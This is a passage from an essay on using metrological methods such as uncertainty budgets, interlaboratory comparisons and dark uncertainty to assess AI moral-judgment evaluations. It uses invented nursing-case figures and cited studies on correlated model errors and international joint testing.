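An evaluator could treat the score as the observed 0.72 plus five corrections, one for each source of error. Each correction has a best estimate of zero and a standard uncertainty. All the values below are invented.

| Source | Standard uncertainty | Square | How the evaluator might get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 0.020 | 0.000400 | Chance in drawing 450 cases |
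| Repeats | 0.008 | 0.000064 | 6% of matches change between two identical runs |
| Wording | 0.025 | 0.000625 | Spread of scores across ten reasonable versions of the instructions |
| Grader | 0.030 | 0.000900 | Comparison with human raters, plus a judgment about how well it carries over to new answers |
| Panel | 0.020 | 0.000400 | Spread of scores when the panel is redrawn at random from its own members |
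| Combined | 0.049 | 0.002389 | Square root of the summed squares |

With a coverage factor of 2, the result is 0.72 ± 0.10. An evaluator who counted only the random variation in which cases were chosen would have reported an uncertainty of ± 0.04.

JCGM warns against counting the same uncertainty twice, which the entries for cases and repeats could do. If the model answers each of the 450 cases once, the usual formula gives an uncertainty of 0.021, but this already includes variation between runs. If 6% of matches change between runs, that variation contributes √(0.06/(2 × 450)) = 0.008. Removing it from 0.021 (by subtracting the squares) leaves 0.020 for the cases. The evaluator should remove the effect of repeats from the spread across wordings in the same way.

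The wording entry is the full spread of scores across the ten versions, because the evaluator used only one version for the official score. If the official score were an average over four versions, the entry would be half as large.

The squares show where more work would reduce the combined uncertainty most. Running the model enough times to eliminate the uncertainty from repeats would lower the total only from 0.049 to 0.048, while halving the grader's uncertainty would lower it to 0.041. Evaluators may still be tempted to focus on repeats, because running them is easier than checking graders.

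The calculation assumes that the five errors are independent. They may not be, for example if a new wording makes the model write longer answers that the grader often misreads. JCGM warns that leaving out such dependencies without good reason can lead to wrong decisions.

### Is a rival at 0.78 better?

Suppose the rival model's score has the same uncertainty budget. If all the errors in the two scores were independent, the difference of 0.06 would have a standard uncertainty of √(0.049² + 0.049²) = 0.069, which is too large for the comparison to be of much use. But if both models answered the same cases, and the same grader and panel judged them, some errors affect both scores equally, such as a grader adding 0.03 to each, and these don't change the difference.

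Shared errors cancel when one measurement is subtracted from another, but they add up when measurements are summed. JCGM describes ten 1,000-ohm resistors calibrated against the same standard, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. Connected in series, the resistors have a total uncertainty of 1 ohm, because any error in the standard affects all ten in the same direction. Treating the errors as independent would give only 0.32 ohms. Similarly, if a moral test uses one biased grader for all its cases, adding more cases won't average the bias away.

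If the errors from cases, grader and panel are fully shared, only repeats and wording remain for each model:

√(2 × (0.008² + 0.025²)) = 0.037

At a coverage factor of 2, the evaluator could call one model better only if the two scores differed by more than 0.074. The difference of 0.06 is therefore unresolved, though the rival is still more likely to be ahead.

The wording error stays in the calculation because models react differently to the same change. Moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude's, so using one wording for both models doesn't make the comparison fair. Averaging over several wordings helps much more. If both models answered every case in four different wordings, the standard uncertainty of the difference between their scores would fall to about 0.019, and a difference of 0.06 would be clear.

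Full sharing is an optimistic assumption, though, because a grader may score one model's style higher, and a new set of cases may suit one model better than the other. Pairs of the four models in the Reddit study agreed on only 63% to 77% of verdicts, so the models would not all gain or lose from the same cases. If the errors from cases, grader and panel had a correlation of only 0.5 between the two models, the uncertainty of the difference would be 0.055 with a single wording. The evaluator can check how much of the error cancels by recalculating the difference with other samples of cases and panel members.

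### What if another panel gives 0.58?

Suppose the evaluator scores the same answers against a panel of patients, and the model gets 0.58 instead of 0.72. The panel entry of 0.020 covers chance variation in which nurses took part, but not the choice of nurses over patients. The gap of 0.14 is too large to be explained by chance in who was picked for each panel, so the two groups probably disagree about what a nurse should do.

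The evaluator could still combine the two results. Treating the panels as equally likely to be right adds a standard uncertainty of 0.07 to the budget and gives 0.65, give or take 0.17. That range includes both scores, but it makes a moral dispute look like a measurement problem that a better grader or a larger sample might settle.

There are still reasons to report a single score with a range wide enough to include the uncertainty from an incomplete definition. JCGM says this uncertainty can be so large that the evaluator must include it. A hospital manager who reads "0.72, give or take 0.10" may assume that any sensible panel would have scored the model between 0.62 and 0.82. The wider range would at least prevent that mistake. Managers also tend to want a single figure, and if every group gets its own score, a vendor can advertise the highest one.

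But the combined figure can hide what the manager needs to know. Suppose the rival that scored 0.78 with the nurses scores only 0.50 with the patients. The patients clearly agree more often with the first model, and the nurses may agree more often with the rival. Yet the first model averages 0.65 and the rival 0.64, so a manager who saw only the averages might think it hardly matters which one the hospital buys.

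JCGM also advises against widening the uncertainty to cover a known bias that could be corrected, and against confusing uncertainty with a safety margin. A difference between the two panels can't be corrected in the same way, because a correction requires one right value and the panels don't provide one. The reasoning still applies, though, because stating a known difference between groups tells the reader more than widening the range to cover it.

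Another passage from JCGM suggests how to report the result. In its example, which predates the 2019 reform of the SI, a laboratory could state the voltage of a reference device with an uncertainty of 2 parts in 100 million relative to an agreed value of a physical constant. In volts, the uncertainty was 40 parts in 100 million, because scientists didn't know exactly how the agreed value related to the volt. Both statements were correct, but they described slightly different quantities. A score for "agreement with this panel" is like the first statement and can have a fairly small uncertainty. A score for "moral judgment" would be like the second, except that nobody can quantify the uncertainty in how agreement with the panel relates to moral judgment.

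Whether a difference between scores belongs in the budget depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure agreement with nurses across the country, and two random samples of nurses give 0.72 and 0.69, the difference is sampling error, and asking more nurses would shrink it. If scores from nurses and patients would still differ with larger samples, the difference is *definitional uncertainty*, and the report should give each group its own score and budget. To stop vendors from picking the best result, the evaluator can name the groups before the test and publish all their scores together.

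### The uncertainty of a single verdict

The budget works because a score, unlike a verdict, is a quantity. Suppose a panel votes on whether the nurse should report the error, talk to the colleague or tell the patient, and the votes split 60%, 30% and 10% (these figures are also invented). Calculating a standard deviation would require assigning numbers to the options. Numbering them 1, 2 and 3 in that order gives 0.67. Swapping the numbers of the last two gives 0.90, even though the votes are the same. No fact about the options makes one numbering correct.

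In *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), mostly from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, propose an alternative for systems that sort things into categories, such as land into forest and cropland. Such a system should report a probability for every category instead of a value with a standard deviation. A single number can then summarise how spread out the probabilities are. It should be 0 when one category is certain and highest when all are equally likely.

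Several formulas meet these conditions. With *K* categories, probabilities *p*ₖ and a highest probability *p*ₘ, three of them are:

- normalised entropy: −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ, with logarithms to base *K*
- variation ratio: 1 − (*Kp*ₘ − 1)/(*K* − 1)
- standard deviation from the mode: 1 − √(Σ(*p*ₘ − *p*ₖ)²/(*K* − 1))

The mode is the most likely category. Despite its name, the last formula doesn't need distances between categories, because it uses only the distances between their probabilities. The three can rank the same splits differently:

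| Report / colleague / patient | Entropy | Variation ratio | Standard deviation from the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% / 0% | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 60% / 20% / 20% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Entropy depends strongly on how the probability outside the top category is divided, while the variation ratio doesn't depend on it at all. Bilson and colleagues don't recommend one measure over the other, and metrologists haven't agreed on how to express this kind of uncertainty. For further calculations, the team recommends passing on all the probabilities, because they usually can't be recovered from a summary measure.

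Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked each model for 15 verdicts on each of 200 posts and calculated the normalised entropy of each set of verdicts. It averaged 0.04 for GPT-4.1 and 0.16 for DeepSeek V3, and posts with higher entropy were more likely to get a different verdict after an edit. An evaluator could therefore use a few repeated runs to find cases where a model's verdict needs extra checks for sensitivity to wording.

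If 60% of the nurses on a panel give the same moral judgment, no observation can show whether they are right. Their votes therefore have to be interpreted differently from a land classifier's 60% probability of forest, which expresses uncertainty that a site visit could settle. Bilson and colleagues could check their classifier against labelled land, and they found that its error rate rose from 1.2% to 5.7% on images from a later year. Its probabilities also became less certain.

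The entropy of a panel's votes measures how divided its members are, but not how precisely the panel estimates the split in the wider population. If 10 nurses and 1,000 nurses both split 60/30/10, the normalized entropy is 0.82 in both cases. But the estimated share of all nurses who would choose "report" has a standard uncertainty of about 15 percentage points with 10 nurses and 1.5 with 1,000.

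## What can comparisons between laboratories show when nobody holds the right answer?

An uncertainty budget covers only the sources of error that the evaluator has thought of. If the evaluator has misread a marking instruction, neither the budget nor a repeat of the test will reveal it. But a second laboratory that tests the same model might get 0.60 where the first got 0.72. Even without knowing the right score, both laboratories would then know that at least one of them has made a mistake or that they are measuring different things.

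In metrology, the organiser of an interlaboratory comparison sends the same material to several laboratories, which measure it separately and report their results with uncertainties.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and dark uncertainty

*Repeatability* is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a measurement under the same conditions. *Reproducibility* is how closely they agree when different laboratories measure the same thing with their own staff and equipment. A laboratory can have excellent repeatability and still get results that differ from those of all the others.

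Comparing laboratories can reveal bias without anyone needing to know the true value, as *Interlaboratory comparison of particle filtration efficiency testing equipment* (Sipkens, Perez Calderon and colleagues, 2024) shows for face mask materials. Up to 16 laboratories measured the percentage of fine salt particles that each material stopped. In most of the tests, the laboratories differed by more than their own repeat measurements could explain. Those that got a low result for one sheet of fibreglass paper typically also got low results for stacks of two to five sheets, so they had a persistent bias. Instruments that count particles also tended to give lower results than those that measure scattered light.

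To analyse a comparison, the organiser first calculates a *consensus value*, usually a weighted average that gives precise results more influence. If *n* laboratories report values *x*ⱼ with standard uncertainties *u*ⱼ, the consensus value is

*x̄* = Σ *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ, where *w*ⱼ = 1/*u*ⱼ²

*Cochran's Q* then measures how far the results are from the consensus, relative to their stated uncertainties:

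*Q* = Σ *w*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ − *x̄*)²

If all the laboratories measure the same quantity and have stated their uncertainties correctly, *Q* should be close to *n* − 1, the number of *degrees of freedom*. A much larger *Q* means that the results are more scattered than the stated uncertainties can explain. Metrologists call this extra scatter *dark uncertainty* because it appears only when laboratories compare results.

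The *random-effects model* estimates its size by giving each laboratory a deviation of its own:

*x*ⱼ = *μ* + *λ*ⱼ + *ε*ⱼ

Here *μ* is the value the laboratories have in common, *ε*ⱼ is the ordinary error that the laboratory's stated uncertainty covers, and *λ*ⱼ is everything else that sets the laboratory apart. The usual version assumes that the *λ*ⱼ follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation *τ*, which is the dark uncertainty. A common estimate is

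*τ*² = (*Q* − (*n* − 1)) / (Σ *w*ⱼ − Σ *w*ⱼ² / Σ *w*ⱼ)

or zero if this is negative. When all the laboratories have the same uncertainty *u*, the formula simplifies to *τ*² = *s*² − *u*², where *s* is the standard deviation of their results.

Leaving out *λ*ⱼ can make a result look far too certain. Dixson, Pintar and colleagues (2026), in *Titanic overconfidence*, analysed three methods for measuring lines about 13 nanometres wide, the kind manufacturers etch into computer chips. The random-effects model gave the combined width an uncertainty of ±0.8 nm, while a model that assumed no dark uncertainty gave a figure up to five times smaller. Part of the disagreement between methods may come from the definition of width. Real lines can have sloping sides and be wider at the bottom than at the top, so different methods can measure different quantities under the name "width".

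### The gravitational constant

The gravitational constant *G* determines how strongly two masses attract each other. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (Merkatas, Toman and colleagues, 2019) analysed 16 measurements of it, which range from 6.67191 to 6.67559 (in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²). Although this range is narrow, the measurements differ by more than their stated uncertainties would explain. Their standard deviation is 4.2 times the typical stated uncertainty, and Cochran's *Q*, which tests whether the results are consistent with each other, is 198 on 15 degrees of freedom. Chance alone would produce a value above 25 only about 5% of the time.

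Merkatas and colleagues give two possible explanations: the experiments have unrecognised sources of error, or they are measuring different quantities. The statistics can't show which is right. Most physicists would suspect unrecognised error, because they have strong reasons to think *G* is the same in every laboratory, although one has proposed that a modified theory of gravity explains some of the outlying results.

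The history of the measurements also supports error as the explanation. One team had not corrected for the uneven density of its heavy masses or for the air they displaced. Correcting for both moved its result by more than three times its published uncertainty. Another team had accidentally applied a correction twice.

The size of the dark uncertainty depends on the statistical model. The usual bell-curve model gives 0.00056, in the same units, while one that allows for more extreme deviations gives 0.00127. Merkatas and colleagues also object to adding the same dark uncertainty to every result, because this penalises results near the consensus as heavily as those far away. They prefer a model that sorts the results into overlapping clusters, each with its own dark uncertainty. This seems sensible when all the experiments are meant to measure one constant, but clusters can also form because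 people are trying to measure different things.

### Five laboratories score one model

In an invented example, five laboratories test the same model on the same nursing cases and score it by the share of its answers that count as acceptable advice. Each laboratory reports a standard uncertainty of 0.02, which is smaller than the uncertainty in the earlier budget for a single laboratory.

| Laboratory | Score | Distance from the mean | Squared distance |
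|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.038 | 0.001444 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.058 | 0.003364 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.048 | 0.002304 |
| 4 | 0.58 | −0.082 | 0.006724 |
| 5 | 0.60 | −0.062 | 0.003844 |
| Mean or sum | 0.662 | 0 | 0.01768 |

The uncertainties are equal, so the consensus value is the mean, 0.662. Dividing the sum of the squared distances from the mean by 0.02² gives *Q* = 44.2 on 4 degrees of freedom, far more than the expected 4. The standard deviation of the five scores is 0.0665, so the dark uncertainty is √(0.0665² − 0.02²), or about 0.063, which is about three times the uncertainty each laboratory reported.

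With a coverage factor of 2, the organiser could report a consensus of 0.66 ± 0.06. Ignoring the dark uncertainty would narrow the interval to 0.66 ± 0.02.

Suppose the organiser then discovers that the laboratories used two different scoring guides. Laboratories 1 to 3 used guide A, which accepts any advice that helps prevent similar errors. Laboratories 4 and 5 used guide B, which also requires the model to recommend telling the patient. The average score is 0.71 with guide A and 0.59 with guide B. The laboratories within each group agree very well, with a *Q* of 0.5 on 2 degrees of freedom for the first group and 0.5 on 1 for the second, so no dark uncertainty is left in either. Nearly all of the original *Q* of 44.2 comes from the gap between the groups.

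The consensus of 0.662 therefore falls between the model's scores under the two guides, and where it falls depends on how many laboratories happened to choose each one. If four had used guide B and one guide A, it would have been about 0.61. Recruiting more laboratories would in one way make this worse, because 50 laboratories in the same proportions would produce 0.66 ± 0.02, which looks precise but still isn't the model's score under either guide.

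Excluding the results that don't fit is no better. Dixson and colleagues note that many official comparisons between national laboratories exclude inconsistent results to get a smaller uncertainty. Here, excluding laboratories 4 and 5 would leave 0.71 ± 0.02 and an acceptable *Q*, but it would also remove everyone who thinks the patient should be told.

### Exchanging guides, cases and graders

The two guides are a convincing explanation, but laboratories 4 and 5 may also differ from the others in another way, such as being the only ones to test an older version of the model. To check whether the guides are the cause, the organiser can use a *crossed design*, in which every laboratory scores the model with both guides.

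The table shows three possible results for laboratories 1 and 4, all invented. In every row, laboratory 1 gets 0.70 with guide A and laboratory 4 gets 0.58 with guide B, as in the original comparison.

| What the exchange shows | Lab 1, guide A | Lab 1, guide B | Lab 4, guide A | Lab 4, guide B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores follow the guide | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Scores follow the laboratory | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
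| Scores depend on the combination | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

If the scores depend on which guide is used, the laboratories agree about what the model did but disagree about what counts as good advice. If the scores depend on which laboratory does the scoring, the guides hardly matter and somebody should look for an error, such as the wrong model version. If the score is low only when laboratory 4 uses guide B, the two laboratories are probably reading that guide differently. For instance, laboratory 1 may accept a vague remark about "being open" as advice to tell the patient.

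Statisticians write this as

score = overall mean + laboratory + guide + (laboratory × guide) + remaining error

where the term in brackets covers effects that appear only in particular combinations. Without the exchange, nobody can estimate the terms separately, because each laboratory has used only one guide.

The organiser can treat cases and graders in the same way. With five laboratories, two guides, two sets of cases and two graders, there are 40 possible scores. Laboratories can reduce the work by saving the model's answers and exchanging the files. A sensible first step is to have every laboratory grade the same saved answers. Any remaining differences can't come from the model or its settings, so they must come from the guides or the graders. If the differences disappear, the organiser can look at how each laboratory ran the model.

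Guides can differ because of an oversight as well as a moral disagreement. The writers of guide A may have forgotten to require telling the patient. The organiser could show both groups the answers on which the guides conflict and ask whether they want to change anything. If the first group adds the missing requirement, the problem was a careless definition. If it understands guide B but still thinks that telling the patient is optional, the groups disagree about the ethics, and the organiser should report 0.71 and 0.59 separately because the comparison can't settle which guide to use.

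An exchange between laboratories can't reveal an error that they all share. If the model has memorised the cases, for example, every laboratory will get a score that is too high, and *Q* will still look acceptable. As with harmonised medical tests, agreement doesn't show that the shared value is correct.

### The international joint tests

The closest examples for AI are three joint tests by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which consists largely of government institutes. It ran them in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the February test, which checked whether models respond safely to prompts about subjects such as crime and privacy. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues,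 2026) describes the July test of AI agents, which can use software tools to carry out tasks.

| | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK | The same |
| Languages | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu |
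| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models for data leaks and fraud, two for hacking |
| Differences between sites | Language and annotators, plus the computing environment in two re-runs | Language and annotators, plus settings and prompts at some sites |

In the February test, Singapore ran the models in all ten languages. Japan then repeated the Japanese part and Australia the Mandarin part, with the same settings in a slightly different computing environment. These two re-runs come closest to a check of reproducibility. For the other languages, the participants worked from Singapore's outputs, and each institute's annotators judged outputs in one to three languages.

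This makes differences between languages hard to interpret. Suppose the models had scored 10 points lower in Kiswahili than in French (an invented figure). The models might be less safe in Kiswahili, the translation might be worse, or the Kenyan annotators might be stricter. Vij and colleagues acknowledge that most languages had few annotators and little cross-checking. Having bilingual annotators judge answers in both languages would help separate these causes.

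The institutes also had unequal roles. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that Kenya did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation, and finds no record that it had the right to. An institute in that position is more like part of one large laboratory than an independent laboratory. Kenya contributed more to the design in July, when it wrote ten of the fraud tasks.

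The July test had more overlap between sites. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's judgments of the English results. France and South Korea varied some of the settings. The two AI graders disagreed with human annotators on about 23% and 28% of tasks and were more lenient in most languages.

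The hacking part had the best design for finding out why results differ. The UK, the EU and Australia first ran the same two benchmarks with the same settings to check that their setups were consistent. Each then changed different settings. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's success rate but barely affected the other's. The analysts used a statistical model that, like the random-effects model, accounts for the grouping of results. But hacking tasks have a definite outcome, so this test avoided the hardest problem with moral judgment, which is that nobody holds the right answer.

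In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators who compare models to always use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders. That is good advice for ranking models. But if all five laboratories in the invented comparison had used guide A, they would have agreed on about 0.71, and nobody would have noticed how much the score depends on whether the patient should be told. The guidance doesn't cover *propensity evaluations*, which test how models tend to behave, so there is still no agreed international practice for many moral tests.

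### Why AI models are not independent laboratories

Asking nine AI models for a verdict is much easier than organising nine laboratories, but agreement among the models is strong evidence only if they would otherwise make different mistakes. Developers train AI models on much of the same text and in similar ways, so nine verdicts that the nurse should report the error may not be nine separate pieces of evidence.

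Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models will both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, only 1% of false claims will get past both. With an error correlation of 0.3, the figure rises to 3.7%. With a correlation of 1, it is 10%, because the second model accepts every false claim that the first accepts.

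Choosing models from different developers appears to reduce shared errors only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, reading each model's judgments from its internal activity. By one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models in a pair still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. By another method, that rate was slightly higher for mixed pairs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in answers to a large collection of benchmarks. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and coming from the same company added only about two percentage points. More accurate models were more likely to share their mistakes.

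Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

where *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong.

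Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. This matters less for *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which used multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

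### When models agree about moral questions

Models can disagree a lot on everyday moral dilemmas. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, asked seven models who was to blame in 10,826 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole". They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Repeated runs of the same model scored between 0.37 and 0.89, but no two different models scored above 0.33. In metrological terms, most of these models had fair to good repeatability, but reproducibility across models was poor. For example, Llama 2 blamed the narrator alone in 79% of posts, while Claude Haiku did so in 8%.

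Taken together, though, the seven models came fairly close to the forum's verdicts. When more of them blamed the narrator, a larger share of Reddit commenters did too. This may be because the models' individual leanings partly cancel out, as Llama 2's severity and Claude's leniency would. Sachdeva and van Nuenen used recent posts to avoid any the models had seen in training. But the models could still have learned the forum's general outlook from older posts, in which case their agreement with its verdicts doesn't independently support them. The models are also old, and several are small, and newer ones may disagree less.

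Models that reach different verdicts can still overlook the same things. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared the values that models and people mentioned when explaining their judgments of real dilemmas. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. Several models might disagree about whether a nurse should report an error without any of them considering how reporting it would affect a friendship.

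*EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) used agreement between models as a check on quality. Twenty models estimated how acceptable people in various countries find things like divorce, and explained their reasoning. Each model then judged whether the others' explanations were valid. The study did have reference answers, from large surveys of people in those countries. Models whose explanations were judged valid more often also tended to match the World Values Survey better, with a correlation of 0.74. For a second survey, by the Pew Research Center, the correlation was only 0.39 and not statistically significant.

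Approval from other models can carry some information, at least about what people in a country think. It is probably least reliable where the models share a blind spot. On the World Values Survey, the models' estimates had an average correlation of 0.82 with answers from Western countries but only 0.61 with those from other countries. If the models all misunderstand a country in the same way, they may well approve of one another's reasoning about it. Shared training can easily produce this kind of agreement, and a developer could increase it without improving any model's judgment by training them all on the same answers.

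A few shared errors can be detected without reference answers. Gorbett and colleagues show models a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that both do this share an error. In the nurse's case, two models that accept both "the nurse must report the error" and "the nurse may stay silent" have contradicted themselves, whatever the right answer is. But the method misses a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because this looks the same as agreeing on the right answer. In an example from the paper, two models both accept the false claim in 10 out of 100 pairs. The method detects the 6 pairs in which they also accept the true claim and misses the 4 in which they reject it.

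## Who may set the reference, and should there be more than one?

Two groups can agree on what an AI model told the nurse and still disagree about whether good advice has to include telling the patient. Neither a better grader nor another laboratory will settle this disagreement. But a hospital that wants to compare models has to use some reference, so someone has to decide whose judgments go into it.

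Metrologists have a milder version of this problem. Nothing in nature makes the metre the right unit of length, yet nearly everyone accepts it.

### Why people accept the metre

The exact length of the metre makes no moral difference. If it were 10% longer, someone who is 1.76 m tall would be 1.60 m tall, and their life would otherwise be the same. But the choice of a moral reference can affect people's safety. If hospitals buy only models that match a reference under which nurses may stay silent about harmless errors, more nurses will probably stay silent, and a later patient may get a pill from the wrong bottle.

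People also gain from sharing a unit, because a screw from one country then fits a nut from another. Hospitals and developers would similarly gain from scores they can compare. People who used to measure in feet gave up very little, since a foot is exactly 0.3048 m and they can convert any length. But someone who thinks loyalty to a colleague can outweigh a reporting rule can't convert that view into "must report". If the reference answer is "must report", their view counts as a mistake.

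Finally, states agreed to the metre. Seventeen signed the Metre Convention in Paris in 1875, and others joined later. States could also sign a treaty on a moral reference, which would give it some legal standing. But few citizens have convictions about the length of a metre, so a government can accept it without overruling anyone. A government that signed up to "must report" would overrule many of its own nurses. Signing a treaty also doesn't ensure that people use the standard. The United States was among the first to sign the Metre Convention, and most people there still measure in feet and inches.

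It is also unclear who could start the process. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a country to write the principles for its own AI models, with Denmark as the example. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues admit that whoever designs such a process chooses the participants and the voting rules before anyone has authorised them to. They don't think this makes the effort pointless, but they want the designers to say openly who they are and whose mandate they act on.

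### One reference, several or none

An international body could survey nurses in every member country about the nurse's case and publish a single value, much as the WHO does for a vial of antibodies. Every hospital could then compare models on one scale, even in countries that can't afford to produce their own reference.

A single reference value might not describe any of the groups it averages. In an invented example, 80% of nurses choose "must report" in a country where hospitals don't punish mistakes, and 30% choose it in a country where nurses who report errors often lose their jobs. Counting the countries equally gives 55%. If the first country has nine times as many nurses and each nurse counts equally, the value is 75%. A model that recommends reporting 55% of the time would match the equal-weight value exactly but be 25 points off in both countries. No measurement can show which weighting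 is right, so the countries would have to negotiate the weighting.

A single reference makes more sense for cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether a nurse may alter a patient's chart to hide an error. The weighting hardly matters in such cases, though they are mostly useful for detecting serious faults.

Alternatively, producers could publish a separate value for each named group. In 90% of its answers, the model from earlier told the nurse to report the error. If 62% of nurses and 80% of patients choose "must report", an evaluator would report that the model is 28 percentage points above the nurses and 10 above the patients. Both statements are true, and the evaluator can make them without deciding whether nurses or patients are right. The hospital can then choose the reference that suits its purpose and defend that choice to its staff.

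However, someone has to decide which groups get a reference. A professional association can pay for a careful survey of nurses, but patients who speak little of the local language probably can't pay for one. A survey of people who despise some minority could also be flawlessly conducted, but no hospital should want to match their views. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that surveys and weighted votes can't justify curtailing fundamental rights. Separate references would therefore need some limits that no panel can vote away. Setting these limits is also a moral choice, but probably a less disputed one than the nurse's question.

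Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes something similar for models that the US government buys. A citizens' council would approve several constitutions (written principles for AI behaviour), and each model would have to follow one of them, so more than one kind of model would be acceptable. It would also be useful to know whether a single model can follow different references when asked to, but Snoswell and colleagues found that only 13 of the 69 papers they reviewed tested whether users can steer a model's moral judgments.

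The most modest arrangement would set no reference values and only require benchmark makers to disclose whose judgments they used. For the nurse's case, a disclosure might read "may stay silent, by majority vote of 120 online workers, hospital experience unknown". This takes little effort, needs no new authority and leaves the moral question open. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a critique of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, argues that the more thorough such a document is, the more it seems to resolve questions that the public should still be debating. An official answer key could easily have the same effect.

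But disclosure doesn't make scores comparable, and neither does GrandJury's record of votes. The hospital knows to be wary of the 120 workers, but it can't work out how the model would have scored with nurses in their place.

For contested cases, several named references seem the best of these options, with disclosure as a minimum for everyone. International agreement on the procedure, such as how to sample people and what to put on a certificate, would still be useful. The choice of procedure matters less morally than the choice of values, so it is a little more like the choice of the metre. But the procedure isn't neutral either. For example, if it allows only the answers "must report" and "may stay silent", respondents can't choose to speak privately with the colleague.

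### Comparing a model with many countries

*Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Sydney, comes closest to a working system of several references. It uses the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about subjects such as religion and abortion for about forty years. Johnson's World Values Benchmark, developed at Google in 2022–23, asks a model adapted survey questions and obtains a probability for each permitted answer. It compares these probabilities with the answers from each country, without setting a pass mark or treating any answer as correct.

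Small changes in wording strongly affected the models' answers, so Johnson asked each question in 6 to 20 versions and averaged the results. The models also tended to give answers such as "very important" whatever the question. Johnson estimated this tendency in neutral contexts and corrected for it.

The benchmark measures the distance between people and the model in two ways. If *p* is the share of people who give an answer and *q* is the model's probability for it, they are

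- L1 distance: Σ |*p* − *q*|
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

The choice between L1 distance and KL divergence matters when a minority disagrees with the majority. In an invented example, 88% of people give one answer and 12% give another. Model X assigns these answers probabilities of 78% and 22%, and model Y assigns them 98% and 2%. The L1 distance is 0.20 for both models, but the KL divergence is 0.03 for X and 0.12 for Y because Y assigns so little probability to the minority's answer. Johnson relied mainly on KL divergence for this reason.

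The thesis reports results for PaLM, a Google model from 2022, so they are weak evidence about current models. The country PaLM most resembled depended on which questions were used. Its answers were closest to those of Americans on belief in hell and on whether freedom matters more than security, but closest to answers from Russia and Vietnam on whether people would object to homosexual neighbours. When Johnson combined ten questions to place PaLM on a well-known map of the world's cultures, it landed near Spain and Luxembourg.

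The corrections also moved PaLM a long way on the axis from traditional to secular values. The larger version scored 0.35 with single questions and 0.78 after both corrections. The corrections seem reasonable, but a report that gave only the final position would hide how much that position depends on them.

Companies would use the benchmark, which Johnson describes as "not a moral truth detector", to show policymakers and affected communities which values a model reflects. These groups would then discuss whether the model suits their purpose. But national averages can hide deep divisions within a country. The survey also has no question about a colleague's medication error, so someone would have to recruit a panel for the nurse's case.

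### Who sits on the panel

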